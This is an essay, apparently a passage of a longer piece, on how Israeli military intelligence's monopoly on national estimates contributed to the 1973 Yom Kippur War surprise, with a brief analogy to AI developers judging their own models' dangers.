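# Israeli Military Intelligence's Monopoly on National Estimates before the 1973 Yom Kippur War, and What It Suggests about AI Developers Assessing Their Own Models

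## Israel's warning system in 1973 and the agency that ran it

Egypt and Syria began the Yom Kippur War by attacking Israel together at about two in the afternoon on 6 October 1973. Egyptian troops crossed the Suez Canal into the Sinai peninsula, and Syrian armour drove into the Golan Heights. Israel had captured both territories in the war of June 1967. The fighting lasted nineteen days and killed more than 2,600 Israeli soldiers. Israel recovered from its early defeats and came out ahead militarily, but the surprise shook the country, and the intelligence failure behind it is among the most closely studied of the twentieth century.

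The army had planned on days of warning but got about nine and a half hours. The Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry into the surprise, found that the head of military intelligence gave notice only at about 4.30 on the morning of the attack. He expected it at six in the evening, but it came four hours earlier. Until that morning, he and his analysts had rated the probability of war as low.

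He headed AMAN, the intelligence branch of the army's General Staff, also called Military Intelligence. AMAN alone produced Israel's national estimate, the assessment that political leaders use to make decisions, so ministers who doubted it had no other estimate to compare it with. The companies that develop advanced AI models are now in a somewhat similar position, because they largely judge for themselves how dangerous their models are, and other people act on that judgement.

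### Why the army needed warning

David Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister, built the country's military doctrine on deterrence, early warning and decisive victory, as JISS's *Time to Revise Israel's Military Doctrine* recounts. Israel needed early warning largely for economic reasons. After the 1949 armistice agreements, it could not afford a large standing army, and its economy needed the workers. Instead, according to the columnist Oren (2022) in *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War*, the army combined conscripts serving two and later three years, a small cadre of career soldiers to lead them, and a large body of reservists who trained every year and returned to their units in an emergency.

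On an ordinary day, most of Israel's soldiers were civilians. Calling them up and getting them to the front took about two days. If the order came too late, a thin line of conscripts would face whole armies. But each call-up would stop the economy, and Oren notes that the country could not have borne repeated false alarms.

Before 1967 Israel had almost no ground to give up, and an armoured breakthrough might have cut the country in two. In the south, however, distance gave it an advantage. Shai (2020), in *Golda Meir*, explains that the Egyptian army was camped west of the Canal, some 300 kilometres from the Israeli border, while Israel's reserves were only about 100 kilometres from the border. If AMAN noticed the Egyptians leaving their camps, the reserves could mobilise, cross the border and take up positions in Sinai before the Egyptians got there.

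The victory of 1967 gave Israel territory but removed this margin, because an attacker no longer had to make a long, visible march before the first shot. Egyptian and Israeli soldiers now faced each other across the Canal, and in the north only a few metres separated the two sides. Israel's reserves had to travel some 400 kilometres. *Israel's National Security*, a study of Israeli strategy after the war, reports that Yigal Allon, the deputy prime minister in 1973, defended the new lines by arguing that secure borders would let small standing units hold back an invasion until most of the reserves had mobilised. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the standing units are ready to fight alone for a while.

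### From the collectors to the cabinet

Information about Egypt and Syria passed through a fairly short chain of people on its way to a decision.

| Post | Holder in October 1973 | Part in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Commander of Unit 848, AMAN's signals unit | Yoel Ben-Porat | Intercepted communications |
| Head of the Mossad, the foreign intelligence service | Zvi Zamir | Ran agents abroad and passed on their reports |
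| Head of AMAN's Egypt desk | Yonah Bendman | Interpreted the reports on Egypt |
| Head of AMAN's Research Department | Aryeh Shalev | Turned reports from all collectors into assessments |
| Director of Military Intelligence | Eli Zeira | Headed AMAN and presented its estimate |
| Chief of staff | David Elazar | Commanded the army and recommended mobilisation |
| Defence minister | Moshe Dayan | Answered for the army in the cabinet |
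| Prime minister | Golda Meir | Led the cabinet and settled disputes within it |

Shalev had run research since the autumn of 1967 and had done much to shape how the department worked. By 1973 his title was assistant to the Director. Zeira took over AMAN only in October 1972, after serving as Dayan's aide-de-camp, commander of a paratroop brigade and military attaché in Washington. Ben-Porat and Bendman were more junior, and the public learned more about their part when Israel released their testimony to the inquiry. *Declassified Yom Kippur War papers reveal new insights into '73 intel units* describes that testimony.

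Meir had no military background, but the men around her had extensive military experience. Dayan and the trade minister, Haim Bar-Lev, had both been chief of staff, and Allon had commanded the Palmach, a Jewish strike force from before independence. They were well qualified to question an intelligence officer, but by Shai's account they mostly accepted what AMAN told them.

Ministers also heard the estimate from AMAN's own officers. Ben-Gurion, who was both prime minister and defence minister, had insisted on reporting to the cabinet himself on military and intelligence matters, but Dayan regularly brought in senior officers to do it. Shlaim (1976), in *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates*, argues that this blurred the line between the responsibilities of ministers and soldiers. It also meant that the defence minister no longer had to put the estimate into his own words and defend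 it to his colleagues, which might have been a useful test.

### What the monopoly covered

AMAN had a monopoly on assessing intelligence, though the Mossad also collected it. The Agranat Commission found that for many years before the war, AMAN was the only body that did intelligence research and evaluation, and its estimate was the only one that the chief of staff, the defence minister, the prime minister and the cabinet received. The commission thought this had grave effects on how the government interpreted its information in October 1973. The Mossad had excellent agents, including its best known, Ashraf Marwan, a highly placed Egyptian whom some Israelis still suspect of having been a double agent. But it had no research unit and no formal duty to work out what its agents' reports meant when taken together.

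In *Intelligence in the Prime Minister's Bureau*, the former Mossad chief Zamir (2016) writes that AMAN had "complete exclusivity" in the national assessment. The defence minister's staff meeting, the main forum for discussing security, excluded anyone with a different assessment, including the Mossad. Critical reports reached the leadership only with the interpretation of AMAN's researchers attached, which in Zamir's view often emptied a report of its meaning. Meir had no intelligence staff to help her form her own view, so she depended almost wholly on Dayan and the General Staff.

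Zamir was not neutral, since AMAN had discounted his agency's work and he was arguing for a new intelligence staff beside the prime minister when he wrote. But the commission's description matches his on the central point, and The Cairo Review (2023) adds that the army's Egypt experts openly disdained the Mossad's human sources, including Marwan. Their disdain mattered more than it would have in a system with several assessors, because there were no other analysts to take the same reports seriously.

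AMAN's monopoly had limits. Zamir attended some of the prime minister's consultations and could reach her directly. After meeting Marwan in London, he sent word that war would start on 6 October. The message went to Meir's military secretary, Israel Lior, who woke her with it at 3.50 that morning, according to the Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out*. A plain enough warning could therefore reach Meir without going through AMAN, but no professional staff outside AMAN were spending months developing a rival interpretation of ambiguous evidence.

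Oren (2022) notes in *Whatever Happened to Alternative Views in Intelligence Analysis?* that the intelligence staffs of the air force, the navy and the territorial commands could also make assessments within their own fields. But their officers were more junior and did not see everything that the national collectors brought in.

AMAN also lacked some information. Meir told only three or four confidants about her secret contacts with Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, and the American statesman Henry Kissinger. Zeira later complained that this had deprived him of key information. He had a point, because AMAN alone was responsible for judging Sadat's intentions and it did not know what Sadat was offering in private.

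### How one agency came to hold it

Unlike its counterparts in most Western countries, Israeli military intelligence led on political questions. A parliamentary inquiry, the Knesset's *The Committee of Enquiry into the Intelligence System* (2004), traced this arrangement to the state's first years, when the government relied on the army for many kinds of national tasks because the army had organisation, resources and people. Military intelligence took on political research and signals interception in that period, though neither was naturally its job.

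AMAN began as a junior part of the military staff. Israel had copied the British staff model, in which the intelligence chief ranked below the chief of operations, and the first heads of military intelligence were colonels. Intelligence became a full department of the General Staff, headed by a general, only in the 1950s, when Dayan was chief of staff.

At first, AMAN shared the job of strategic assessment with others. For the state's first two decades, Oren writes, the foreign ministers had the key role, supported by experienced diplomats, and Ben-Gurion rarely let officers below the chief of staff attend ministerial meetings. AMAN also had a formidable competitor in Isser Harel, who ran both the Mossad and the Shin Bet, the domestic security service. Harel took a more pessimistic view than AMAN of a veiled Soviet threat in 1956 to strike Israel, and of German scientists' work on rockets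 for Egypt in the early 1960s.

Roll (2025), in *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?*, dates the military's lead in national assessment to the earliest days of the state, which seems to contradict this. Both accounts are probably right. The army had the largest body of analysts early on, but ministers could still hear other views from people with enough standing to press them. Over the 1960s those people left or lost influence, while AMAN's analysts stayed.

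Harel's departure was the turning point. He fell out with Ben-Gurion over the German scientists in 1963, and Ben-Gurion forced him out and put the Director of Military Intelligence in charge of the Mossad. Shortly before leaving office himself, Ben-Gurion asked the former chief of staff Yigael Yadin and the long-serving cabinet secretary Ze'ev Sherf to examine the whole intelligence community.

Ben-Gurion had been both prime minister and defence minister, so military intelligence had reported to him in either role. Roll explains that he worried a successor who was only prime minister might know less than the defence minister. The Lavon affair of 1954, a covert operation that went wrong, probably played a part as well, as did Israeli intelligence's failure in 1960 to notice in time that Egypt had massed armour in eastern Sinai.

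Yadin and Sherf proposed strengthening the Foreign Ministry's research department so that it could write independent assessments and act as a counterweight to AMAN. They also wanted the prime minister to have an intelligence adviser, who would help the government reach its own view. Yadin still thought AMAN's director should remain first among equals, with others giving second opinions.

The report had little effect, though accounts differ on how much of it Israel carried out. Oren wrote in December 2022 that nobody ever acted on it. His article from April that year is more specific and more convincing. In it, he wrote that Levi Eshkol, who succeeded Ben-Gurion, carried out some of the report and moved the Shin Bet from the Defence Ministry to the prime minister's office. Roll says that Eshkol left the recommendations largely unimplemented. The parts Eshkol adopted did not create a second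 assessor.

Eshkol did give the idea of an adviser a half-hearted trial. Sherf held a post of that kind first, and then Eshkol appointed Harel, as the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Israeli News Briefs* reported at the time. According to Time's *Israel*, the new head of the Shin Bet objected to anyone meddling in security and twice threatened to resign, so Eshkol left Harel with nothing to do for ten months. Oren remembers the adviser doing more, sitting in on or even chairing meetings of the intelligence chiefs, but he recalls the same ending, in which Harel quarrelled with his rivals and with Eshkol and the post disappeared. An adviser with no organisation of his own was bound to clash with chiefs who had one, and Eshkol disliked friction.

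Israel's gravest dangers were military and immediate, and building a civilian alternative to AMAN would have cost money. These were respectable arguments for leaving AMAN in the lead, but they do not show that a country is better off with no second opinion at all. Roll attributes the arrangement's survival mainly to inertia, AMAN's resistance and politicians' lack of interest. Eshkol, and Meir after him, left analysis to AMAN and spying to the Mossad, and for some years this seemed to work.

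### The conception

By 1973 AMAN's estimate rested on a premise that Israelis came to call "the conception". The Agranat Commission set out its two clauses:

- Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel, and above all to hit the main airfields and so paralyse the Israeli air force.
- Syria would launch an all-out attack only together with Egypt.

Together, the clauses made it easier to judge how likely war was. Syria's decision depended on Egypt's, and Egypt's depended on equipment that AMAN could count, either long-range strike aircraft or surface-to-surface missiles, which would have to come from the Soviet bloc. By this reasoning, war on either front was unlikely as long as Egypt lacked them. *Perception, Misperception and Surprise in the Yom Kippur War* (Ben-Zvi, 1995) reports that Israel's leaders expected to keep air superiority into the mid-1970s.

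The conception came from good sources, and for a time it accurately described the thinking of Egypt's leaders, who wanted to win back Sinai but doubted they could while Israel controlled the sky. Zeira inherited it from AMAN's researchers when he took over, and he reinforced it. Shalev told the commission that he had been willing to re-examine it from time to time, but the commission found that his department's papers always stayed within its framework.

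Shai describes a related belief, that the Arab armies were afraid of Israel's and knew they would lose. In September 1973 AMAN still attributed the absence of war to the Arabs' low opinion of their own air forces. An army investigation after the war found that Egypt and Syria knew how much weight Israel gave this belief and supplied plenty of false information about their fears.

In 1972, Sadat changed his aim to a limited war with the weapons he already had. His army would cross the Canal and seize and hold a strip of Sinai, and the shock would start a political process that might return the rest. In the plan that Marwan passed on in October 1973, the strip was about ten kilometres wide. Egypt still lacked the bombers it needed to reconquer all of Sinai, but a campaign for this strip didn't need them as long as something else kept Israeli aircraft away from the crossing.

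Egypt already had another way to counter the Israeli air force. On the night of 7 August 1970, as a ceasefire ended the War of Attrition, the long exchange of fire along the Suez Canal, Egypt began moving Soviet-made anti-aircraft missile batteries forward into the canal zone. Israel had lost five Phantom jets attacking such batteries, and Zamir writes that this gave the Egyptian command growing confidence in them. Sadat did not need long-range bombers to wreck Israel's runways, because missiles that made the sky over the Canal too dangerous for Israeli aircraft were enough for his purposes.

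Israel knew about the missiles. Aharon Yariv, Zeira's predecessor as Director, judged that the move showed far-reaching aggressive aims, and that a change in the balance in the air might lead Egypt to attempt a massive crossing. AMAN's comprehensive assessment gave his view no prominence and treated the batteries as a problem for another war of attrition. This is evidence against blaming the conception on a lack of information, or on Zeira alone.

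Zamir said that he had also given AMAN direct reports of Sadat's new strategy, but Zeira denied it. Either way, the premise no longer matched Egypt's thinking, and the commission called it obsolete in practice. The Algemeiner's *The Yom Kippur War* (2020) spreads the blame more widely, holding the army's leadership no less culpable than the intelligence corps for missing the change in Sadat's thinking. That seems fair, since generals and ministers could have considered for themselves that he might shift from conquest to a limited war for political ends. Dayan came close to doing so in the spring of 1973, when, as Ben-Zvi quotes him, he said that the Arab states might fight out of frustration with the stalemate, whatever the military balance. But he meant it as a long-term danger and drew no practical conclusion from it until late September.

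### The promise of warning

A low-probability estimate still left some chance of war, so the army relied on Zeira's promise that AMAN would detect any intention to launch an all-out war early enough for an orderly call-up of the reserves. In May 1973 he said of an Egyptian crossing, "I can promise a warning on the subject". His confidence came partly from the quality of Israel's sources in Egypt, which included secret listening devices that the country's leaders regarded as insurance against surprise.

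The Egyptian army was already at the Canal, so Israel could not count on seeing a long march before an attack. In a discussion before the war, Meir, a civilian, asked the obvious question: "How will we know when we know?" By Shai's account, the answer was mainly about spotting the Egyptians clearing their positions along the Canal, which AMAN associated with a new war of attrition and not with a full invasion. Nobody explained how AMAN would get the days of warning that mobilisation needed.

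The promise of warning was a weaker safeguard than it looked, because it depended on the estimate and was likely to fail if the conception was wrong. Agents and listening posts could report that tanks were moving, but the Research Department decided whether the movement meant war. Analysts who were sure that Egypt would not attack would tend to read an army massing at the Canal as an exercise, and so see no reason to give a warning.

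The Agranat Commission found no grounds for such an absolute promise of warning, but the army had based its defence plans on it. The General Staff assumed the reserves would always arrive in time, so it had prepared no detailed plan for the regular forces to stop a full Egyptian and Syrian attack by themselves.

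## The war alarms of December 1972 and spring 1973

In Eli Zeira's first eight months as Director of Military Intelligence, Israel twice received reports that Egypt was about to open fire. He judged war unlikely both times, and none came. The second time, Dayan and Elazar prepared the army anyway, so Zeira looked like the better judge when the danger passed.

### December 1972

The Suez Canal had been quiet since the ceasefire of August 1970. According to the Israel State Archives' summary of the minutes, this began to change in the autumn of 1972, when Sadat replaced his war minister, he and his senior officers talked openly of war, and Egypt moved large quantities of advanced equipment to the canal zone. In November the Mossad's sources reported that Sadat had ordered his army to open fire at the end of December and then prepare for a bigger operation, but that he might not go through with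 it.

On 1 December Meir called in Dayan, Elazar, Zeira, Zamir and Israel Galili, a minister without portfolio whom she often consulted. Dayan, who spoke first, expected Egypt to renew the fighting early in 1973 and Syria very probably to join in, but he expected local shooting along the Canal, not a full-scale war.

Zeira gave a separate estimate for each size of attack. He put the chance that Egypt would try to cross the Canal at "close to zero", and the chance of a new war of attrition at "very small". He considered a helicopter raid into Sinai, to fire a mortar or rocket at a military target for propaganda, more likely but still improbable. He thought Egypt had lost confidence when its Soviet experts left that summer, and that it feared a military failure would weaken it in the diplomatic talks expected in 1973.

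Elazar accepted the estimate but did not let it determine what the army did. He said Israel still had to make all the necessary preparations, because Sadat could "do illogical and stupid things", such as expelling the Soviet experts. He also raised the possibility of a simultaneous attack by Egypt and Syria, which he thought improbable. If one looked imminent, he wanted to hit Syria first.

Zamir doubted both men's evaluations and wanted Israel to assume that fighting could break out in any scenario. But he too expected local incidents and not a war along the whole Canal, "more or less along the lines" that Zeira had described. If the Mossad had had its own research staff in December 1972, it might well have given Meir the same answer about a crossing.

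But Zamir also said that Sadat would make "a small war, of the type for which they are preparing", together with Syria. A staff with time to study that remark could have asked what type of war the Egyptian army was preparing for. The answer, a limited war that began with a crossing of the Suez Canal, would have been important.

The full cabinet met two days later. Zeira told the ministers that opening fire would be "an illogical act" for Egypt, though he granted that logic did not always work in the region. The ministers of tourism, religious affairs, immigrant absorption, social welfare and health warned against relying too much on logic to judge the chance of war. Zerach Warhaftig, the minister of religious affairs, thought Egypt's actions were very logical in the long run. Dayan agreed with Zeira's reasoning but pointed out that it left Egypt with no way out of its troubles at home and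 abroad, so Egypt might open fire on any given date.

Meir's view was that "it isn't logical, it shouldn't happen, but it might". Sadat was in difficulty at home, and Egypt had concluded that the United States would not pressure Israel, so he might open fire together with Syria to break the stalemate. This was close to what he did ten months later. Yet the only decision made at the meeting was that Meir and Dayan could approve light artillery fire on the Syrian border if Syria bombed Israeli settlements.

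The ministers had found a fault in the estimate, since it depended on Sadat weighing the risks as an Israeli officer would. But they had no analysts of their own to tell them why Egypt was moving equipment to the Canal.

In the following weeks Israel learned that Sadat had given up his plan for the moment, and the ceasefire on the Canal held. Zeira's estimate had proved correct. It is less clear that his reasoning was sound, because the news implied that Sadat had planned to open fire and then postponed it.

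### The warnings of April 1973

The second alarm came while Egypt was also trying diplomacy. In late February 1973 Sadat's adviser Hafez Ismail began secret talks with Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. *The October 1973 War* (Kipnis, 2023) describes an outline Kissinger put to Israel in March, under which Egypt would regain sovereignty over Sinai but Israeli forces would stay at key points there, possibly for many years. Meir refused because she wanted to annex part of Sinai. In April, while Egypt was waiting for Kissinger to set a date for a second meeting, Israel received specific information that Sadat meant to go to war in May.

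The General Staff discussed the danger of war on 16 April. Shalom's *The Roots of the “Preconception” before the Yom Kippur War* quotes one speaker, most likely Zeira, as saying that the Soviet Union opposed a war and would make this clear, but that the Egyptians, once they had decided to fight, would do so "even if the Russians tell them 'no'". *האצת תהליכי בניין הכוח בצה"ל ערב מלחמות* (2011), an Israeli army study of how the force speeds up its preparations when war looks near, dates the declaration of the "Blue-White" alert to the same day.

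Two days later Meir held a consultation with Dayan, Galili, Elazar, Zamir and Zeira. Kipnis writes that after the three chiefs reported, the discussion proceeded on Dayan's assumption that war would come sooner or later. Galili asked whether Israel could do anything to prevent it, by which he meant Kissinger's outline, and he returned to the outline several times. Meir kept turning the discussion to practical matters such as fuel stocks and the air-raid shelters, many of which people had filled with old furniture.

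Meir also wondered how to inform the cabinet without causing a panic. She, Dayan and Galili agreed to tell the other ministers about the warnings but not about the possibility of avoiding war by negotiating. At this stage, one false alarm had not made her complacent. She said it would be wrong to suggest to ministers that they could discount the danger because earlier signs had proved false, and that they had to know war was possible within weeks.

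On 19 April, according to The Algemeiner, Elazar asked Mordechai Hod, the air force commander, what precautions would deter an attack. Hod told him to rely on the air force, saying it could make up for the shortage of tanks in Sinai and hold off any Egyptian beachhead for 24 hours. Hod assumed that Israeli aircraft could operate freely over the Canal despite Egypt's missile batteries there.

Zeira presented AMAN's estimate to the cabinet on 24 April. According to The Jerusalem Post's account of the released minutes, he reported in full the warnings from authoritative sources that Egypt and Syria would launch an air and ground war within the next month. He nevertheless rated the likelihood that Egypt would open fire in May as low, or "very small" in Shalom's translation. He argued that Egypt knew it could not win with the forces it had, so it was exaggerating the threat of war to make the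 world believe in it.

Zeira also argued that neither great power wanted a war, and that the Soviet Union kept telling the Arabs one would end in disaster. Shalom's impression from the long survey is that Zeira thought Egypt could not ignore Soviet interests. If Zeira was the speaker at the General Staff eight days earlier, he had been much less sure of this there than he was in front of the ministers.

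Meir was wary of such arguments, as she had been in December. According to the released minutes, she said that Israel's neighbours did not always act logically, and that once a war had broken out it made no difference whether starting it had made sense. But the ministers around her were weighing the danger without knowing that Egypt had made an offer and Israel had turned it down.

### Preparing despite the estimate

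Dayan and Elazar kept preparing. QOSHE's *How onetime rising star Eli Zeira’s successive miscalculations cost his country* (2025) describes Blue-White as a redeployment to get the army ready for war, which Zeira opposed, arguing that the Arabs knew they were not ready to fight. In May, Dayan told the General Staff, "Gentlemen, prepare for war!" According to Kipnis, Israel's leaders expected war in the second half of 1973.

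Political concerns limited the preparations. When Elazar presented the war plans to Meir and Dayan on 9 May, he said the army did not want to "inflate preparations" in a way that served Egypt's political aims without a war. If tension rose, Kissinger might use it to press for negotiations, which Meir did not want. Elazar also assumed in his planning that Israel would not strike first.

The alert was expensive, and after it had passed critics could say that the army had spent the money on a war that did not happen. The army study instead treats the declaration of 16 April as the start of about half a year of preparation that ended when the war began, compared with about a year before the Sinai campaign of 1956 and three weeks before the war of 1967. The study also argues that an army can improve its readiness substantially within a few months of deciding to do so, mainly by training its troops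 better rather than by adding new weapons. On this view, Dayan and Elazar were right to prepare, even though they expected the war in the wrong month.

### Why Egypt did not attack in May

There are three explanations of the quiet spring, and they give Zeira different amounts of credit.

In the first, Sadat intended to attack in May but agreed to wait. QOSHE reports that Syrian President Hafez Assad asked for the delay because the Soviet Union had promised him advanced weapons, including anti-aircraft missiles and tanks, and his army needed a few months to absorb them. If so, Zeira was right by luck, since he had said that the Arabs would not fight and they had only postponed the attack.

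Shai also believes that Egypt and Syria intended to go to war that spring but that Soviet pressure stopped them. This account reflects better on Zeira, who had told the cabinet that Moscow opposed a war. Soviet opposition would still have been a poor basis for confidence, since the pressure might not work a second time.

Kipnis disagrees with both. He holds that Egypt made no real preparations for a war in May, and that the warning expressed Sadat's wish to pressure Kissinger. He adds that Egypt's army chiefs planned to finish preparing only in the autumn and had picked possible dates in September or October. If so, Zeira understood the May threats correctly and was also right that Egypt was not yet ready.

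Kipnis's timetable for the Egyptian army makes his account of May plausible, but the account also suits his larger argument that Israel's refusal to negotiate caused the war much more than any mistake by AMAN did. That argument is easier to make if Sadat was only threatening war in the spring. The other two accounts fit better with the warnings Israel received. Choosing between the accounts is hard without Egyptian and Syrian records.

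Which account is correct matters less for what Israel should have concluded at the time. In all three, Egypt held back because it was waiting for Syria's new weapons, for Moscow to relent, or for its own preparations and Kissinger's diplomacy to run their course. It had not given up on war, and the Israeli army had not permanently deterred it. Any of these reasons for waiting could lapse by the autumn, and Kipnis's account even implies a date.

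Elazar had hoped that Israel's precautions would deter an attack. None of the three authors credits Blue-White with deterring one, but nobody in Israel could have ruled that out in the summer of 1973. If the alert had deterred Egypt, the men who ordered it would have made Zeira's estimate come true by preventing a war.

### How the quiet outcome changed the next alarm

Insiders praised Zeira as the one general who had stayed calm. According to QOSHE, neither Dayan nor Elazar would afterwards readily challenge his analyses. Some officers had doubted him from the start. Danny Matt, a paratroop commander who heard him lecture soon after his appointment, told a general that he would have preferred an intelligence chief "less certain about things". But this objection to Zeira's character was hard to press when he had just been proved right.

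Dayan's view changed greatly over the summer. In May he had told the generals to prepare for war. *Surprise Attack* (Chorev, 1996) reports that by July he expected no general war in the next ten years, while AMAN thought the Arabs could not carry out their threats until some time in 1975. On 17 July Dayan explained his reasoning to senior members of the security establishment at a Tel Aviv theatre. Shalom finds that much of the speech was about relations between the superpowers. Dayan concluded from Nixon's June meeting with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, that neither wanted a war. He said the Arabs were "justly disappointed" and Israel was "rightly satisfied".

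The false alarm was probably not the only cause of this change. An election was due in October, and Shalom acknowledges that it may have influenced the speech. But Dayan could hardly have spoken so confidently in July if Egypt had attacked in May, or even if Israelis had widely believed that it came close to attacking.

The quiet spring also changed how analysts read the evidence. According to Shai, the belief that Israel's army deterred the Arabs gained most of its strength in April 1973, when AMAN's forecast of no war came true despite the signs on the ground. When similar signs appeared in September, AMAN called them false alarms. Egypt had looked ready for war in the spring and not fought, so its troops near the Canal now seemed less alarming. Anyone who wanted to call up the reserves would have to explain why this time was different and ask the country to pay again.

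Some of this was reasonable, since a source deserves less trust when it gives a date for a war and the date passes quietly. But Marwan's warnings came with a condition that was easy to forget once the date had passed. Kipnis notes that when Marwan gave dates for a war in the year before it began, he stressed that a diplomatic move by the United States, the Soviet Union or Israel would keep Sadat from giving the final order. Ismail and Kissinger met for a second time on 20 May. The quiet in May therefore did not prove Marwan wrong, and it left open what Sadat would do if diplomacy failed.

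### What a record of two correct estimates is worth

Zeira had now judged two alarms correctly, and Israel's leaders took this as evidence that he could tell a false alarm from a real one. A calculation with invented numbers illustrates why it was poor evidence.

Suppose a prime minister has one of two assessors and does not know which. Assessor A has skill, and says that the probability of war is "low" in 90% of false alarms but only 30% of real ones. Assessor B has no skill and always says "low". The prime minister initially thinks that either is equally likely, so her odds of A against B are 1:1.

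Two false alarms follow, and each time the assessor says "low". The chance of A saying "low" both times is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the chance for B is 1, because B always says "low". The prime minister multiplies her even odds by the ratio of these chances, which gives 0.81:1. The probability that she has the skilled assessor has fallen from 50% to about 45%.

Two correct answers have made it slightly more likely that the assessor is useless, because someone who always says "low" is right about every false alarm. After ten false alarms, the odds that the assessor is useful would fall to about 0.35 to 1.

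| Record so far | Odds of A against B | Probability that the assessor is A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1:1 | 50% |
| Two false alarms, both called "low" | 0.81:1 | 45% |
| One false and one real alarm, both called "low" | 0.27:1 | 21% |
| One false alarm called "high" | B ruled out | 100% |

The third row bears on the dispute about May. If Sadat meant to attack and put it off at Assad's request, it may be fairer to count the spring alarm as a real one that Zeira called "low". His record would then be much worse than it looked, even though no war had broken out. The last row gives the assessor credit for a mistake because a false alarm at least shows that he is able to raise an alarm.

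We can use the same numbers to work out how much a "low" should have reassured anyone. Suppose the prime minister initially thinks a new alarm has a 20% chance of being real. If she knew her assessor was A, a "low" should reduce this to about 8%. If she knew it was B, the chance should stay at 20%, because B's answer carries no information. If she didn't know which she had, and had only the two quiet alarms to go on, it should fall to about 15%. She would be wrong to act on an untested assessor's "low" as though the chance were 8%.

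Unlike assessor B, Zeira gave reasons for his estimates and different probabilities for different kinds of attack, so his superiors could have judged him on those as well as on the results. But they would have needed help. Chorev, an Israeli colonel, points out that nobody outside the intelligence community had the knowledge to check whether it could give warning of a war. He also cites General Ehud Barak as saying that even inside the community, estimates of how much warning to expect were largely speculative.

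After May, it would have been worth asking why Egypt had not attacked and whether that reason would still hold in the autumn. But asking those questions was AMAN's job, and AMAN had little reason to reopen an estimate that had just come true.

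## Warnings and dissent that did not change the estimate

In the eleven days before the war, AMAN received many reasons to reconsider its estimate. King Hussein of Jordan warned Meir in person, and at least seven Israeli intelligence officers came to doubt AMAN's judgment that war was unlikely. Some told only a superior, who did not pass their doubts on. Others reached Shalev or Zeira, who overruled them. Ministers did not learn of these officers' doubts.

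### King Hussein's warning

Jordan was officially at war with Israel, but Hussein had lost the West Bank and East Jerusalem in 1967 and did not want to fight again. Ynetnews reports that he had met Meir in secret at least twelve times since she became prime minister in 1969. On 23 September 1973 he asked for an urgent meeting, and two evenings later he flew to a Mossad guesthouse north of Tel Aviv.

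Two weeks earlier, King Hussein had been in Cairo with Sadat and Assad. According to Brookings' *Enigma*, they kept him out of their discussion of war plans but asked whether Jordan would join an attack on Israel, and he told them to leave him alone. He came away certain that neither man would put up with the situation for much longer.

Hussein also had evidence from inside the Syrian army, where Jordanian intelligence had recruited a general. According to Ynetnews, he told Meir that Syrian units, with their aircraft and missiles, had spent the past two days in "pre-jump positions", ready to attack. Syria was passing this off as an exercise. He added that no one could be sure what it meant. When Meir asked whether Syria might start something without Egypt, he replied, "I don't think so. I believe they will cooperate."

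Meir's question exposed the weak point of the conception. AMAN held that Syria would attack only together with Egypt. If Syria was now getting ready to attack, Egypt probably was too, and AMAN would have to give up its premise that Egypt was not prepared to fight. AMAN's leaders were sure about Egypt, so they concluded instead that Syria must be planning something smaller. Uri Bar-Joseph (1998), in *A Short Journey to the Heart of the Intelligence Failure*, a study he wrote for AMAN, finds that throughout the crisis they based the probability of war on their view of Egypt's intentions. They were less certain about Syria's intentions, but gave them less weight.

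Several Israelis listened to Meir's meeting with Hussein from another room. One was Lieutenant Colonel Zusia Keniezer, who headed AMAN's Jordan desk and had studied Hussein for years. Reuven Hazak, the Shin Bet officer in charge of the arrangements, recalled long afterwards that an intelligence officer jumped from his seat and said "War!" Ynetnews identifies that officer as Keniezer. Hazak also remembered Meir telling her assistant, "This will be bad." During a break she telephoned Dayan, who promised some reinforcements for the Golan.

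The next day Dayan discussed the warning with Zeira, Shalev and others. Brookings reports that they dismissed it as too vague and probably guesswork. AMAN thought that, at worst, Syria might carry out a limited operation in revenge for an air battle on 13 September, in which Israel had shot down a dozen Syrian fighters. Hussein's remark about Egypt dropped out of the discussion. Bar-Joseph found no direct or indirect trace of the meeting in AMAN's written reports.

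Keniezer tried to get the remark restored, telling Shalev it meant that war was coming with both Egypt and Syria, but Shalev rejected this. Keniezer also gave the gist to his counterpart on the Syria branch, who did not routinely see information from the king. Shalev called him an "alarmist" and would not listen to his assessment.

Few other people had the chance to form an opinion. Meron Medzini, Meir's press spokesman at the time, writes for the Indian institute MEI that the cabinet never discussed her meetings with Hussein. She told only the small circle of ministers and officials who met at her home on Saturday nights. Hagai Mann, the intelligence officer of Northern Command, was watching the same Syrian units that Hussein had described, but he did not know that the September meeting had taken place.

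AMAN had some reason to be cautious about Hussein's warning. He gave no date and admitted he was unsure what the Syrian deployment meant. By Medzini's account, he had also warned of war in late April and on 9 May, and no war had followed. Later statements about the meeting are unreliable, both those that emphasize the warning and those that minimize it. In 1993 Zeira said that Meir had received a warning of war from a very senior Arab figure, which shifted some of the blame from himself to her. Hussein, who did not want Arabs to see him as a traitor, maintained that he had known nothing of the plans.

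The record of the conversation indicates that Hussein warned that war was likely and would probably come on two fronts, but did not say when it would start. His warning was not enough to justify calling up the reserves on 26 September, but it was enough to justify re-examining the assumption that Egypt would not fight without long-range bombers.

On 29 September American intelligence sent Israel an updated version of Syria's war plan. Bar-Joseph's *Between Two Failures*, a later comparison of 1973 with the Hamas attack of 2023, traces the information to the Jordanians, so it was less independent than it looked. But it was detailed, and it described an attack by three infantry divisions with two armoured divisions behind them. On 2 October AMAN's Syria branch circulated the plan with the comment that Syria was unlikely to carry it out in the near future, partly because there was no sign that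 Egypt was ready to resume fighting.

### Officers in the commands and the navy

Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov tracked the Egyptian army's units and their positions for Southern Command, which was responsible for the Sinai front. On 1 and 3 October, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*, he gave his superior, Lieutenant Colonel David Gedalia, documents that pointed to Egyptian preparations for war.

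Gedalia fully accepted AMAN's view that Egypt was holding an exercise. He held the papers back, so AMAN's leaders did not see them and Southern Command appeared to agree with AMAN. Had the leaders read the papers, they might well have rejected the lieutenant's argument, since they had far more information than he did. But they would at least have known that an officer who followed the Egyptian army every day did not believe the explanation they were giving to ministers.

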